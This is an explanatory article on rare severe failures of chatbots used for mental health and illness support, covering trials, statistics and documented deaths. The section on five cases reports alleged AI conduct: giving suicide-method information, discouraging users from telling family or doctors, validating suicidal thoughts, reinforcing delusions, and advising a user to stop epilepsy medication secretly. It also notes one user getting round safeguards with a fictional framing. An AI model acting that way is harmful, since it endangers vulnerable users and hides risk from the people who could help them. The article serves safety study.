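# Rare severe failures of conversational AI in long-running care relationships

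## What a care relationship with a chatbot is and what counts as a severe failure

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, which is software that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Many people use chatbots for comfort, for something close to therapy, or for help in living with an illness, and some keep going back to the same one. A care relationship is the repeated use of one chatbot, over weeks or longer, for emotional support, treatment or help with an illness. The term applies whether or not the help is any good.

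Most people who use chatbots this way come to no harm, but a few conversations have preceded a suicide or a psychotic episode. A system can help most of its users and still fail a handful of them disastrously, and the usual ways of evaluating it will detect the benefits but miss the disasters. *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a release from the US research organisation RAND, reports that 92% of the young people who had gone to a chatbot for mental health advice called it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers caution that chatbots' tendency to flatter may have inflated the figure. Even an accurate figure would not rule out rare disasters. RAND surveyed 1,009 people, so if conversations go badly wrong for one user in ten thousand, the sample probably contained no such user, and someone who has died cannot answer a survey. The wider public is more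 pessimistic than the users. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than to help lonely people, against 19% who think the reverse, but this is also an opinion about the usual case.

The deaths alone do not show that chatbots caused harm either. In *Chatbot Safety*, Insel, a psychiatrist who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, notes that people in outpatient therapy also die by suicide. He cites an estimate that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal intent, and at that scale some users would die even if the software did no harm. For him the real question is whether chatbots make things better or worse. That is a fair question about users as a whole, but a system could lower the total number of deaths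 and still have a defect that contributes to some of them and that its maker could have fixed.

### Three kinds of system, and who uses them for care

Some companies make chatbots specifically for mental health or care. Insel names Ash, Therabot and Flourish as examples of these purpose-built systems. Some people also choose to use general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, for care. Services such as Replika and Character.AI offer companion chatbots, which they present as friends or partners.

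The best recent usage figures for the United States come from a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 20% of adults reported using chatbots for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. The breakdown in Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) has a steep slope:

| Use of chatbots, % of US adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
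|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 27 | 25 | 17 | 11 |
| Emotional support or advice | 20 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Companionship | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Other surveys give much larger numbers for companionship, mostly because of their wording. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users", but using a chatbot for amusement was enough to qualify. Only a fifth of that group, or about 5% of internet-using adults, had turned to one when lonely, which is close to Pew's 4%. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* reports a British government survey of 2,000 people in which 33% had used AI for "emotional purposes" over the past year, but only 5% had used a bot made specifically to be a friend or romantic partner. In the outlier, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps*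 (2026), 35% of US adults said they had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users, though some respondents may have counted ChatGPT as a companion app.

In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. The three kinds therefore describe what makers offer, and much less how a given person uses it. A great deal of companionship, and probably most informal therapy, takes place on general-purpose assistants. Purpose-built systems are the hardest to count, since Pew's list of brands includes none of them, but they do reach patients through health services. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* describes University of Sussex research on 4,000 users of a therapy app in Britain's National Health Service. Emotional bonds with the software seemed to help people start recovering, but also risked closing vulnerable users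 into a "self-reinforcing" bubble.

Care also includes help with physical illness. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found in June 2026 that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. These include learning more about a doctor's diagnosis (22%), understanding lab results (20%) and getting help deciding whether to see a doctor at all (15%). A wrong answer in this last case can keep someone who needs a doctor at home. For people with a long-term condition, the relevant figures come from a December 2025 survey of about 8,000 adults by the digital health firm Rock Health, reported in EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles*. Of those who used chatbots for health, 59% had looked for treatment options for a diagnosis they already had, and 55% had checked facts about prescription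 drugs and side effects.

Older people use chatbots least, but some have an unusually close relationship with one. ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a device like a small lamp with a swivelling head beside a touch screen. According to Fortune (2026), it starts conversations when the user enters the room, suggests stretching exercises and gives medication reminders, and some people have had one since 2019. It falls between a companion and a purpose-built system because state offices for the ageing distribute it as a form of support. In a New York pilot that began in 2022, nearly 1,000 older adults used it for an average of 28 minutes a day, five days a week, according to Fortune (2025). PYMNTS's *AI Is Becoming the New Companion for Aging Americans* reports that 94% of clients using the device felt less lonely. This figure is self-reported and may leave out clients who had stopped using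 it.

Nearly all these surveys count anyone who has ever used a chatbot, including people who asked a single question about a rash and have no care relationship with it. A few measure regular use, which is closer to a care relationship. Good Morning America reported a finding by KFF, a US health policy organisation, that 29% of Americans use AI tools at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024. In the RAND survey, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, and nearly 43% of those did so at least monthly, or about one in twelve of the whole age group. Even monthly users could be spreading their use over several systems. The number of people in care relationships is therefore unknown, but it is certainly smaller than the headline figures and still very large.

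### What makes the relationship long-running

A language model does not retain any memory of the user from one message to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the surrounding software passes the model the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, and the model generates its reply from that text. The context window is the largest amount of text the model can process at once. A turn is one message and its reply, and a session is several turns in one sitting. A session usually fits in the context window, but a conversation that someone keeps open for weeks may not, and then the software has to drop the earliest turns or replace them with a summary.

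Stored memory carries information from one session to another. The software saves notes about the user ("lives alone", "started a new antidepressant in May") or searches old conversations, and inserts what seems relevant into the context window in later sessions. From earlier sessions, the model sees only what the software saved and retrieved, and either step can go wrong. If someone mentions wanting to die during a long session about job applications, the software might save only "is looking for work".

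Even a perfect record of past conversations would not provide therapeutic continuity, which *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from memory. A therapist who hears about a crisis one week will come back to it the next, while an assistant may have the same crisis in its stored notes and answer an unrelated question without mentioning it.

The user's side of the relationship also changes. Min and colleagues write that many people who end up using a chatbot for mental health support did not start with that in mind. They begin with everyday queries and disclose painful things only after trust has built up. The researchers' experiments used chat histories donated by 22 people, each covering at least six months, with a median of 364 sessions per person. These were regular users who had already raised health topics, so they are not typical, but their histories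 give an idea of how much ordinary talk can surround a disclosure. Similarly, a survey by the Oxford Internet Institute found that most British users of language models had been using them for more than a year, and 31% of regular users went to them for personal or emotional support.

The maker of a purpose-built system can ask a new user about diagnoses, medication and past suicide attempts before the first session. A general-purpose assistant takes on the role gradually while helping with other tasks, with no intake interview and often without anyone else knowing. Of the young people in the RAND survey who used chatbots for mental health advice, 63% had told nobody. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that 39% of the group in the Elon survey had told AI things they would not tell other people. Most users do have someone else to turn to, but Verasight's *Most Americans who use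 AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* (2025) found that 17% of a small sample of 353 did not, which leaves them with no obvious backup if the chatbot fails.

### Distress, failure and harm

A severe failure is an output or omission by the system that could plausibly contribute to serious harm. A serious adverse event, a term from clinical trials, is a death, a life-threatening event, a hospital admission or a lasting disability that occurs during use, whatever its cause. Trial investigators record these events before judging what caused them, because the cause is often unclear at the time and a pattern may appear only when they compare groups. A user's distress alone does not count as either, and neither term implies that the system caused harm.

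Ruth is 71, has heart failure and lost her husband in the spring. She has talked to a general-purpose assistant most evenings for four months, and its stored memory includes her diagnosis. One night she writes that she cannot see the point of going on. The assistant asks her directly whether she is thinking of suicide, gives her the number of a crisis line and suggests that she ring her sister, which she does. This exchange does not count as a failure of the system, even though Ruth was in distress.

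Two weeks later Ruth is in good spirits and mentions that her shoes feel tight and that she has gained three kilos since the weekend. In someone with heart failure, sudden weight gain and swelling can mean that fluid is building up, and are a reason to call the clinic promptly. The assistant attributes this to salty food and offers a soup recipe. This is a severe failure, although Ruth is not in distress. No harm results because her daughter visits the next morning, notices her swollen ankles and phones the clinic. In December Ruth slips on an icy step and spends a week in hospital with a broken hip. This is a serious adverse event, but the chatbot did not cause it.

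In a version of the story with caused harm, the daughter would have stayed away, and Ruth would have believed the reply and waited until she needed an ambulance. The failure would then probably have contributed to the harm, but that depends on what Ruth would have done without the assistant. She might have called the clinic, or she might equally have ignored the problem with her ankles.

Defining failure by what an output could plausibly lead to requires someone to judge plausibility, and clinicians will not always agree. But defining it by what actually happened would be worse, because whether the soup recipe counted as a failure would then depend on whether there was a daughter in the house.

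The example also shows why a reviewer cannot always judge a reply by itself. The same advice would be harmless to a healthy 30-year-old who had eaten crisps all weekend. Tanaka, who leads a research group on the physics of AI at NTT Research, argues more generally in *Mental health AI use may be popular but is it safe* that a safe sentence does not guarantee a safe relationship. He worries that nightly reassurance from an always-available listener gradually displaces family, friends and clinicians. Even if no single reply is a severe failure, the omissions can add up, for example if months of comforting replies never encourage a user who is getting worse to see a doctor.

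### Looking for rare cases

Makers try to catch dangerous moments with a risk classifier, a separate program that flags messages or conversations suggesting danger. How well it can work depends heavily on the base rate, the share of users or conversations in which that danger is present. On a popular general-purpose assistant, nearly all messages come from people in no danger. Even a classifier that misjudges very few of these messages can raise more false alarms than true ones, because there are so many of them. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real, is then low. The same classifier would have a higher positive predictive value in a system built for people with severe depression, because more of the users are at risk.

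The base rate also depends on whether one counts messages or users. A person in danger may send hundreds of ordinary messages and a single alarming one, so the share of messages that are alarming is much smaller than the share of users who are in danger.

A false negative is a case of real risk that the safeguards missed. Making a classifier more sensitive reduces false negatives but causes more false alarms, which can also do harm, as when a grieving person who wanted to talk gets a crisis number instead. False negatives are harder to count than false alarms because reviewers can find false alarms by checking the flagged conversations, while the missed cases are mixed in with all the unflagged ones.

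The number of failures also depends on which safeguard is being assessed. Insel describes a review of 20,000 real conversations by Slingshot, the company behind Ash. A language model first picked out 800 as high-risk, and clinicians then examined those that Ash's own classifier had not flagged. They found 80 with real risk, but Ash had given an appropriate crisis response in 77 of them, so Insel counts 3 false negatives. That count is right if the safeguard is the chatbot's reply, but if it is a flag that brings in a human, all 80 were missed. Both numbers are minimums, since nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the first model missed.

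## What clinical trials can and cannot rule out

Ruth's broken hip had nothing to do with her assistant, but the cause of harm is rarely so clear in a single case. A randomised controlled trial addresses this by assigning people at random to the chatbot or to an alternative, such as a workbook or a place on a waiting list. The groups should then be alike apart from the treatment, so if one has many more hospital admissions, the treatment is the most likely reason. Randomised trials are therefore the best method for separating harm a system caused from harm that would have happened anyway.

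Researchers have tested generative chatbots, which use a language model to write replies instead of picking them from a script, on a few hundred people at a time for a few weeks or months. Trials of this size and length can measure a change in the average symptom score, but they are much too small and short to detect a failure that affects one user in ten thousand.

### The main trials

The most informative trials tested three purpose-built systems. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of a chatbot called Therabot in 2025, and National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes it in detail. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Limbic Care, an app that teaches exercises from CBT, a treatment that works on habits of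 thought and behaviour. A larger and longer trial followed in April 2026, when Shoshani's *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* reported on a platform called Kai among university students in Israel.

| | Therabot | Limbic Care | Kai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 106 | 322 | 336 |
| Comparison | Waiting list (104 people) | Digital workbook (209 people) | Group therapy, or waiting list |
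| Length | 4 weeks, then 4 weeks' access without prompts | 6 weeks | 12 weeks, then 3 months' follow-up |
| Average result | Depression score fell 3.5 points further | No difference in anxiety or depression | Anxiety score about 2.2 points better than in either comparison group |

Participants in the Therabot trial had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire with a maximum score of 27, Therabot users' scores fell by an average of 6.13 points in four weeks, and a fall of 5 counts as clinically meaningful. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) gives the trial the top evidence rating, "Excellent". That seems fair for average benefit, although the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform.

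Safety in this trial depended partly on trained staff, who read every Therabot reply after it was sent and contacted the user if it was inappropriate. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for instance when it had given medical advice. Most of the 15 presumably involved a user in distress, while the 13 were failures by the system, though not necessarily severe ones. Therabot users sent 260 messages on average, so there was about one correction per 2,000 replies, or one for every eight users. The per-reply rate sounds far more reassuring, although both rates count the same 13 corrections. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025)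 adds that use rose at times such as the middle of the night, when a correction may have been slow to arrive. The trial did not test Therabot without staff reviewing its replies.

The Limbic Care trial used a harder comparison, a workbook with the same CBT exercises. The app group opened the app 2.4 times as often as the other group opened the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, yet symptoms improved equally in both groups. Every week the researchers asked participants whether they had had any new adverse physical or mental health event, whatever its cause. At least one was reported by 36.96% of the 322 app users and 38.28% of the 209 people with workbooks, and none of the events met the international criteria for a serious adverse event. App users could also rate their conversations. They marked one of 1,222 as harmful, and a therapist who reviewed it judged the chatbot's behaviour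 benign.

This is decent evidence against a common harm, but it doesn't fully rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two percentages, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 10 points fewer app users with an adverse event to 7 points more.

PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* reports that the students in the Kai trial had mild to moderate distress. The average anxiety score fell by about a point in the group using Kai and rose in the other two groups. The effect on depression was weaker and, according to Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants*, was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for other variables. A university news release on EurekAlert! describes a human support team on duty around the clock, which Kai's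 software alerts to signs of acute risk.

Company ties are common in this research. Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai (ConsultantLive, 2026), and Limbic employs members of the team that tested Limbic Care. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-site trial of the Flourish app, and its first two authors work for the app's company and sit on the company's board. A randomised comparison can still be valid despite these ties, but they matter more when someone has to judge whether the software caused a bad event.

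Other trials are smaller. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* compared a generative version of Woebot (81 people) with a rules-based one (79 people) for two weeks, with no follow-up. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, the general-purpose assistant ChatGPT, or assessments alone. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used Slingshot's chatbot, but without a control group, which makes it very hard to distinguish harm caused by the chatbot from coincidence.

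### What zero events means

A report of no serious adverse events invites the reader to conclude that the risk is close to zero. How close depends on the number of people. Suppose that each user has the same chance, p, of a serious event during the trial, and that one user's outcome does not affect another's. The chance that a given user has no event is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n users has one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

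(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For the 322 Limbic users, the upper bound is 3/322, or 0.93%, equivalent to 9,300 people in a million. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the clean record alone cannot rule out any rate below that bound. A clean record in a smaller study rules out even less. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026) reports no adverse events among 19 students given a chatbot alongside group counselling, which leaves open a risk as high as about 15%. Pooling trials lowers the bound only slowly. If all 764 chatbot users in the Therabot, Limbic and Kai trials had gone without a serious event, the bound would still be 0.39%, or 3,900 in a million.

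Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 users without a single event. That would not happen among people with depression or anxiety, because some of them would be hospitalized whatever they used. Researchers would instead have to compare rates in two groups. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a risk of 2 in 10,000 from a background of 1 in 10,000, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 235,000 people in each group, some 700 times the size of the Limbic or Kai group. This is why researchers also try to forecast rare failures from test data.

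The bound also assumes that the researchers heard about every serious event. In the last week of the Limbic trial, 17% of app users did not complete the survey, and people in hospital are less likely to fill in a form than people at home. If the surveys recorded only half of all serious events, the bound would double to 1.9%. The bound also does not apply to severe failures, because most of them, like Ruth's soup recipe, are not followed by a serious event that such a survey would record.

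### How exposure adds up

A care relationship gives a rare failure many chances to occur. If a system fails severely in a share p of sessions, and every session is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a failure in one session out of 10,000, this gives:

| Sessions | Chance of at least one severe failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 2.0% |
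| 364 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |

The average Limbic user had roughly ten sessions, opening the app 9.6 times in six weeks. A user who has four sessions a week reaches 200 in just under a year, and the median in the chat histories that Min and colleagues collected is 364 sessions. Together, the 322 Limbic users opened the app about 3,100 times. A system that failed in one session out of 10,000 would have a 73% chance of getting through 3,100 sessions without a failure, but it would fail one user in fifty over 200 sessions each.

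The formula assumes that sessions are independent and that every user faces the same risk. That is probably wrong, because a system that handles ordinary worries well may handle, for example, the early stages of psychosis badly. Suppose that 1% of users face an average of one failure per 100 sessions and the other 99% face none. The overall rate is still one failure per 10,000 sessions, and a million users with 200 sessions each would still experience about 20,000 failures. If the risk were equal, about 19,800 people would be affected, nearly always once each. With the risk concentrated in the vulnerable 1%, about 8,700 people (87% of that group) would be affected, with an average of 2.3 failures each.

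The simple formula therefore overstates how many people are affected and badly understates the danger to vulnerable users. Concentrated risk also makes it matter which users a trial includes, because only sessions with vulnerable users can reveal the failures. A random sample of 322 people would include about three such users. If screening excludes them, researchers will see no failures however long the trial runs.

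One person's sessions are also linked to each other. If the software stores a mistaken note about a user and keeps retrieving it, one failure makes another more likely.

### People behind the average

Therabot users' scores fell by 6.13 points on average, but the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals varied around that average, was almost as large, at 6.12. If the changes followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true of questionnaire scores, about 16% of users stayed the same or got worse over the four weeks, and about 3% got worse by at least 5 points.

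The same average could also come from two different groups. If 97% of users improved by an average of 6.5 points and 3% worsened by 6, the overall result would again be a fall of 6.1 points. In a trial arm of 106 people, the second group would be three people. The average would not reveal them, and the spread is so wide that the standard deviation would not either.

People also get worse without a chatbot. On the waiting list the average fall was 2.63 points with a standard deviation of 6.03, and the bell-curve calculation puts about 10% of that group at 5 or more points worse. Serious deterioration was therefore probably less common with Therabot than without it, but the comparison gives only a net figure. If 100 of 1,000 people would get much worse on a waiting list and 35 would with a chatbot, the chatbot might have spared 65 people and harmed nobody, or spared 80 and harmed 15 others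 who would have been fine. A trial can't distinguish these cases because it observes each person either with the chatbot or without it over the same period, never both. Reading the conversations of those who got worse would give some clues.

Recovery rates don't show how many people got worse. Of the Kai users who began with clinical anxiety, 57.9% dropped below the clinical threshold, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. The remaining 42.1% could include people who improved a little, stayed the same or deteriorated.

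Ordinary data cleaning can remove extreme cases. In exploratory analyses, McFadyen and colleagues excluded nine participants, five of them app users, whose change in symptom scores was at least three standard deviations from the average, reasoning that such large differences probably reflected measurement error. The main symptom averages may omit the same people, because the group sizes given for them, 317 and 205, are five and four short of the full groups. Dropping outliers is a reasonable way to make an estimate of the average more stable, and some of the nine may have improved enormously. But it could also remove a user whose depression had suddenly become much worse, because that change would look the same as an error.

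### What researchers record

Serious adverse events do occur in trials of therapy delivered by humans to people with depression. HealthDay's *Therapist-Led Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Aids Depression* (2026) describes a trial in which 334 adults received either CBT from a therapist by instant messaging or their usual care. The therapy group had better depression scores on average, but those scores did not reveal an imbalance in serious adverse events: 12 in the therapy group and 2 in the usual-care group. The researchers judged none of the events definitely or probably related to the therapy. One possible explanation for the imbalance is that therapists in regular contact with patients hear about self-harm that would otherwise go unrecorded.

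*Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression* includes a trial in which 4% of each group had serious events, including deaths and a suicide attempt. At that rate, about 13 of the 322 Limbic users would have had one, but the researchers found none. The two trials recruited different people in different ways, so this difference proves nothing about the app. The Limbic users may have been at lower risk, or the weekly question may have missed some events.

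That question also covered infections, injuries, work stress and family conflict as well as mental health, so more than a third of each group said yes, and a small rise in something dangerous could easily go unnoticed. The category of serious adverse events was so narrow that no events were recorded in it. A suicidal crisis that passed without a hospital admission would not count as serious and could be lost among the answers to the broader question. The same might be true of a decision to stop taking medication. Self-report is especially likely to miss worsening psychosis, because someone whose delusion is growing stronger may not regard it as an adverse event.

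Many trials record less than this one did. *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health* (Hall, Gómez Bergin and Rennick-Egglestone, 2024) cites a review of 23 trials of digital treatments of all kinds. Most had published something about how they would identify adverse events, but only 26% gave the number of events in their main findings, 26% examined whether the events were serious, and 17% examined whether the treatment had caused them. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) lists safety as "not reported" for 13 of 14 chatbot studies, with Therabot the exception. This also suggests that harms are underreported, though an entry in a review's table is weaker evidence than a search through each paper for harms.

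In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies of newer generative systems and still found little systematic monitoring of adverse events, even though the documented failures included missed suicidal thoughts. *The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a broader review of 119 papers, which catalogued 22 types of harm from language-model chatbots but could not establish how often problems such as flattery or invented facts occur. When a paper does not mention harm, readers cannot tell whether the researchers found none or never looked.

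Some of this would be easy to fix. Hall and colleagues cite proposals that researchers compare adverse events statistically between groups and build software alerts for participants whose symptoms pass a set threshold. They also warn against relying on participants to volunteer reports, because few do so in online studies.

### Leaving out the people most at risk

The Kai trial excluded students who had suicidal thoughts, were in a psychotic crisis, took psychiatric medication or were already in therapy. The Limbic trial excluded anyone who reported being at risk of harming themselves or others, along with heavy drinkers, frequent drug users and people whose psychiatric medication had recently changed. Of 2,146 people screened, 682 qualified. In the review that Hall and colleagues cite, 13 of the 23 trials excluded people with more serious and lasting mental illness.

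Researchers have good reason to exclude suicidal people from early trials. Before anyone knows whether a system works, including them exposes them to danger with no known benefit, and researchers running a trial remotely may have no quick way to reach a participant in crisis. Hall and colleagues accept restricted samples as ethically appropriate for a first indication of safety and effectiveness. They argue that larger trials before a wide release should include people like the eventual users, partly because severe illness often goes undiagnosed and some people will use a product meant for much milder problems than theirs.

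Exclusion protects trial participants but not the people who use the product later. Even if new users are asked about suicidal thoughts, their answers only show how they are that day. Someone who is well at sign-up can be in danger six months later. A six-week trial leaves little time for such a change, whereas a care relationship may last for years.

In later trials, the need to protect suicidal people becomes a reason to include them. A suicidal person is safer in a trial where trained staff read the conversations than using the product alone after release. If developers expect suicidal people to use the released system anyway, excluding them from every trial means that they will first use it unmonitored. The case for exclusion is strong in a first trial and weakens as release approaches.

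Until such trials exist, reports of the results should state who was excluded. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that their app "safely enhances user engagement", but their evidence comes from adults who said they were not at risk of self-harm and who used the app for about an hour in total over six weeks. Trials that admit people at higher risk would need staff who can act quickly on an alert, but most of the studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed had limited human oversight and underdeveloped crisis procedures.

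## What the documented deaths and psychiatric crises show

The trials left out most people at high risk, so evidence about the worst outcomes comes mainly from people who used chatbots outside any study. This evidence consists of court filings, journalists' readings of chat logs, doctors' case reports and searches of psychiatric records. In most of these sources, someone had already come to harm before anyone examined what the chatbot did, whereas researchers running a trial follow users from the start.

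### Five cases

The five cases below involve quite different failures. Four ended in a death and a lawsuit, and a legal complaint contains only one side's allegations.

| Case | System | Length of use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 | ChatGPT | About 7 months | Parents sued in August 2025; undecided |
| Alice Carrier, 24, died by suicide in July 2025 | ChatGPT | From 2023, with suicidal disclosures over 18 months | Mother sued in June 2026; undecided |
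| Jonathan Gavalas, 36, died by suicide in October 2025 | Gemini | About 2 months | Father sued in March 2026; still open in June |
| Bowen Wan, 31, died of epilepsy in February 2026 | ChatGPT | From 2023, with advice on stopping medication for about a month | Parents sued in October 2026; no ruling yet |
| Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders | Purpose-built | Testers' short sessions | Withdrawn in May 2023 |

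Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and within about two months was confiding suicidal thoughts to it. His parents allege that it later gave him information about methods, discouraged him from telling his mother and helped him with a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages but the company did nothing. OpenAI denies responsibility. It replied that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he got around its safeguards by pretending to write about a fictional character.

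These two accounts can both fit the same log, because a system can give a hundred good replies and then a disastrous one the next evening. The good replies don't make up for a severe failure, but they do matter in judging how much the system contributed to the death.

The central allegation in the Carrier case is that no human ever found out about her suicidal thoughts. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that, according to the complaint, she expressed them about 41 times in 18 months. Hamit (2026), in *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*, reports allegations that ChatGPT at first directed her to emergency services but later validated her suicidal thoughts and discouraged her from using crisis lines, and that OpenAI's systems neither ended the conversations nor sent them for human review.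 She had told ChatGPT that she did not find crisis lines helpful, according to NDTV's *Canadian Mother Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Encouraged Daughter's Suicide*, so repeating a crisis line's number might not have been enough.

OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. That answers a complaint about the model's replies, but a newer model does not automatically improve the monitoring that human review depends on. The two suits also allege different failures. Raine's parents say the software raised flags and nobody acted on them, while Carrier's mother says nothing reached a reviewer.

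Gavalas's father alleges that Gemini, Google's assistant, convinced his son that he was on a secret mission to free a sentient AI "wife" while federal agents pursued him. Google has said that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. Even if it did, a crisis line referral addresses suicidal thoughts but not a delusion. Other plaintiffs who make similar claims are alive, so doctors can examine them and ask about sleep, drugs and earlier episodes, which is much harder after a death. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused their psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had already shared with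 it.

Wan's case involved a physical illness, epilepsy, which she had lived with for more than ten years. The complaint counts 10,761 ChatGPT messages in September 2025, or about 360 a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. In January 2026 she was looking for a new job and worried that her medication was affecting her speech, so she asked ChatGPT about taking less. It first recommended medical supervision. The suit alleges that it then gave her a plan to stop the drug in about 25 days, advised her to hide this from her doctors, and told her that her confusion and lost time were due to her brain adjusting. If so, the failure resembled the one in Ruth's soup recipe, but it was repeated for weeks.

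Business Standard's *Chinese parents sue OpenAI over daughter's death linked to ChatGPT advice* describes a New York Times review of more than 270,000 messages from Wan's chat history, in which she raised concerns about reducing her medication at least 158 times. Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly did not. OpenAI again expressed sympathy, noted that she had used an older model, and said newer ones are better at recognising when a situation needs urgent attention.

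The chatbot Tessa is the one case without a known victim, but it was still a severe failure because it gave dieting advice in a service for people prone to eating disorders. The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, offered Tessa as a scripted programme to help prevent eating disorders, and researchers had tested the script in a randomised trial. In May 2023, as the charity was closing its human-staffed helpline, an activist tried the chatbot and published replies that recommended counting calories and losing weight. The charity then took Tessa down. The company that ran the software had added generative AI, and the charity said that nobody had told it about the change. The trial could not have revealed the problem because its participants had used different software.

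OpenAI faced 18 similar suits in a coordinated California proceeding in June 2026 and 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, since OpenAI argues that a service falls outside the stricter rules of product liability. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight suits by state attorneys general and five private ones in a single week of October, over a variety of alleged offences. These counts don't show that deaths are rising. Carrier's mother sued 11 months after her daughter died, and publicity about one case can lead other families to look through old chat logs and find a lawyer.

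### What doctors and researchers have recorded

Case reports by doctors usually contain more medical history than lawsuits do. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose psychosis followed drug use and whose false beliefs a chatbot then affirmed. The clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several factors that influenced the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and worsening mental state, but not as the primary cause. This claim is more limited and more believable than the popular label "AI psychosis" suggests. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Unusual cases are also more likely to be published, because doctors have little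 reason to write about a psychotic patient who used a chatbot with no apparent effect.

The best evidence from patient records comes from Denmark, where the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients (Fortune, 2026) in one region's psychiatric services. They looked for notes containing terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", then read them for signs of harm. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for 38 patients, most often involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

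These cases have an advantage over the lawsuits because they did not depend on a lawyer or journalist noticing them. But a patient had to mention the chatbot, a clinician had to write it down, and the researchers had to judge from the note whether harm was likely. Østergaard says in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase in such notes over time. He also believes the study found only "the tip of the iceberg".

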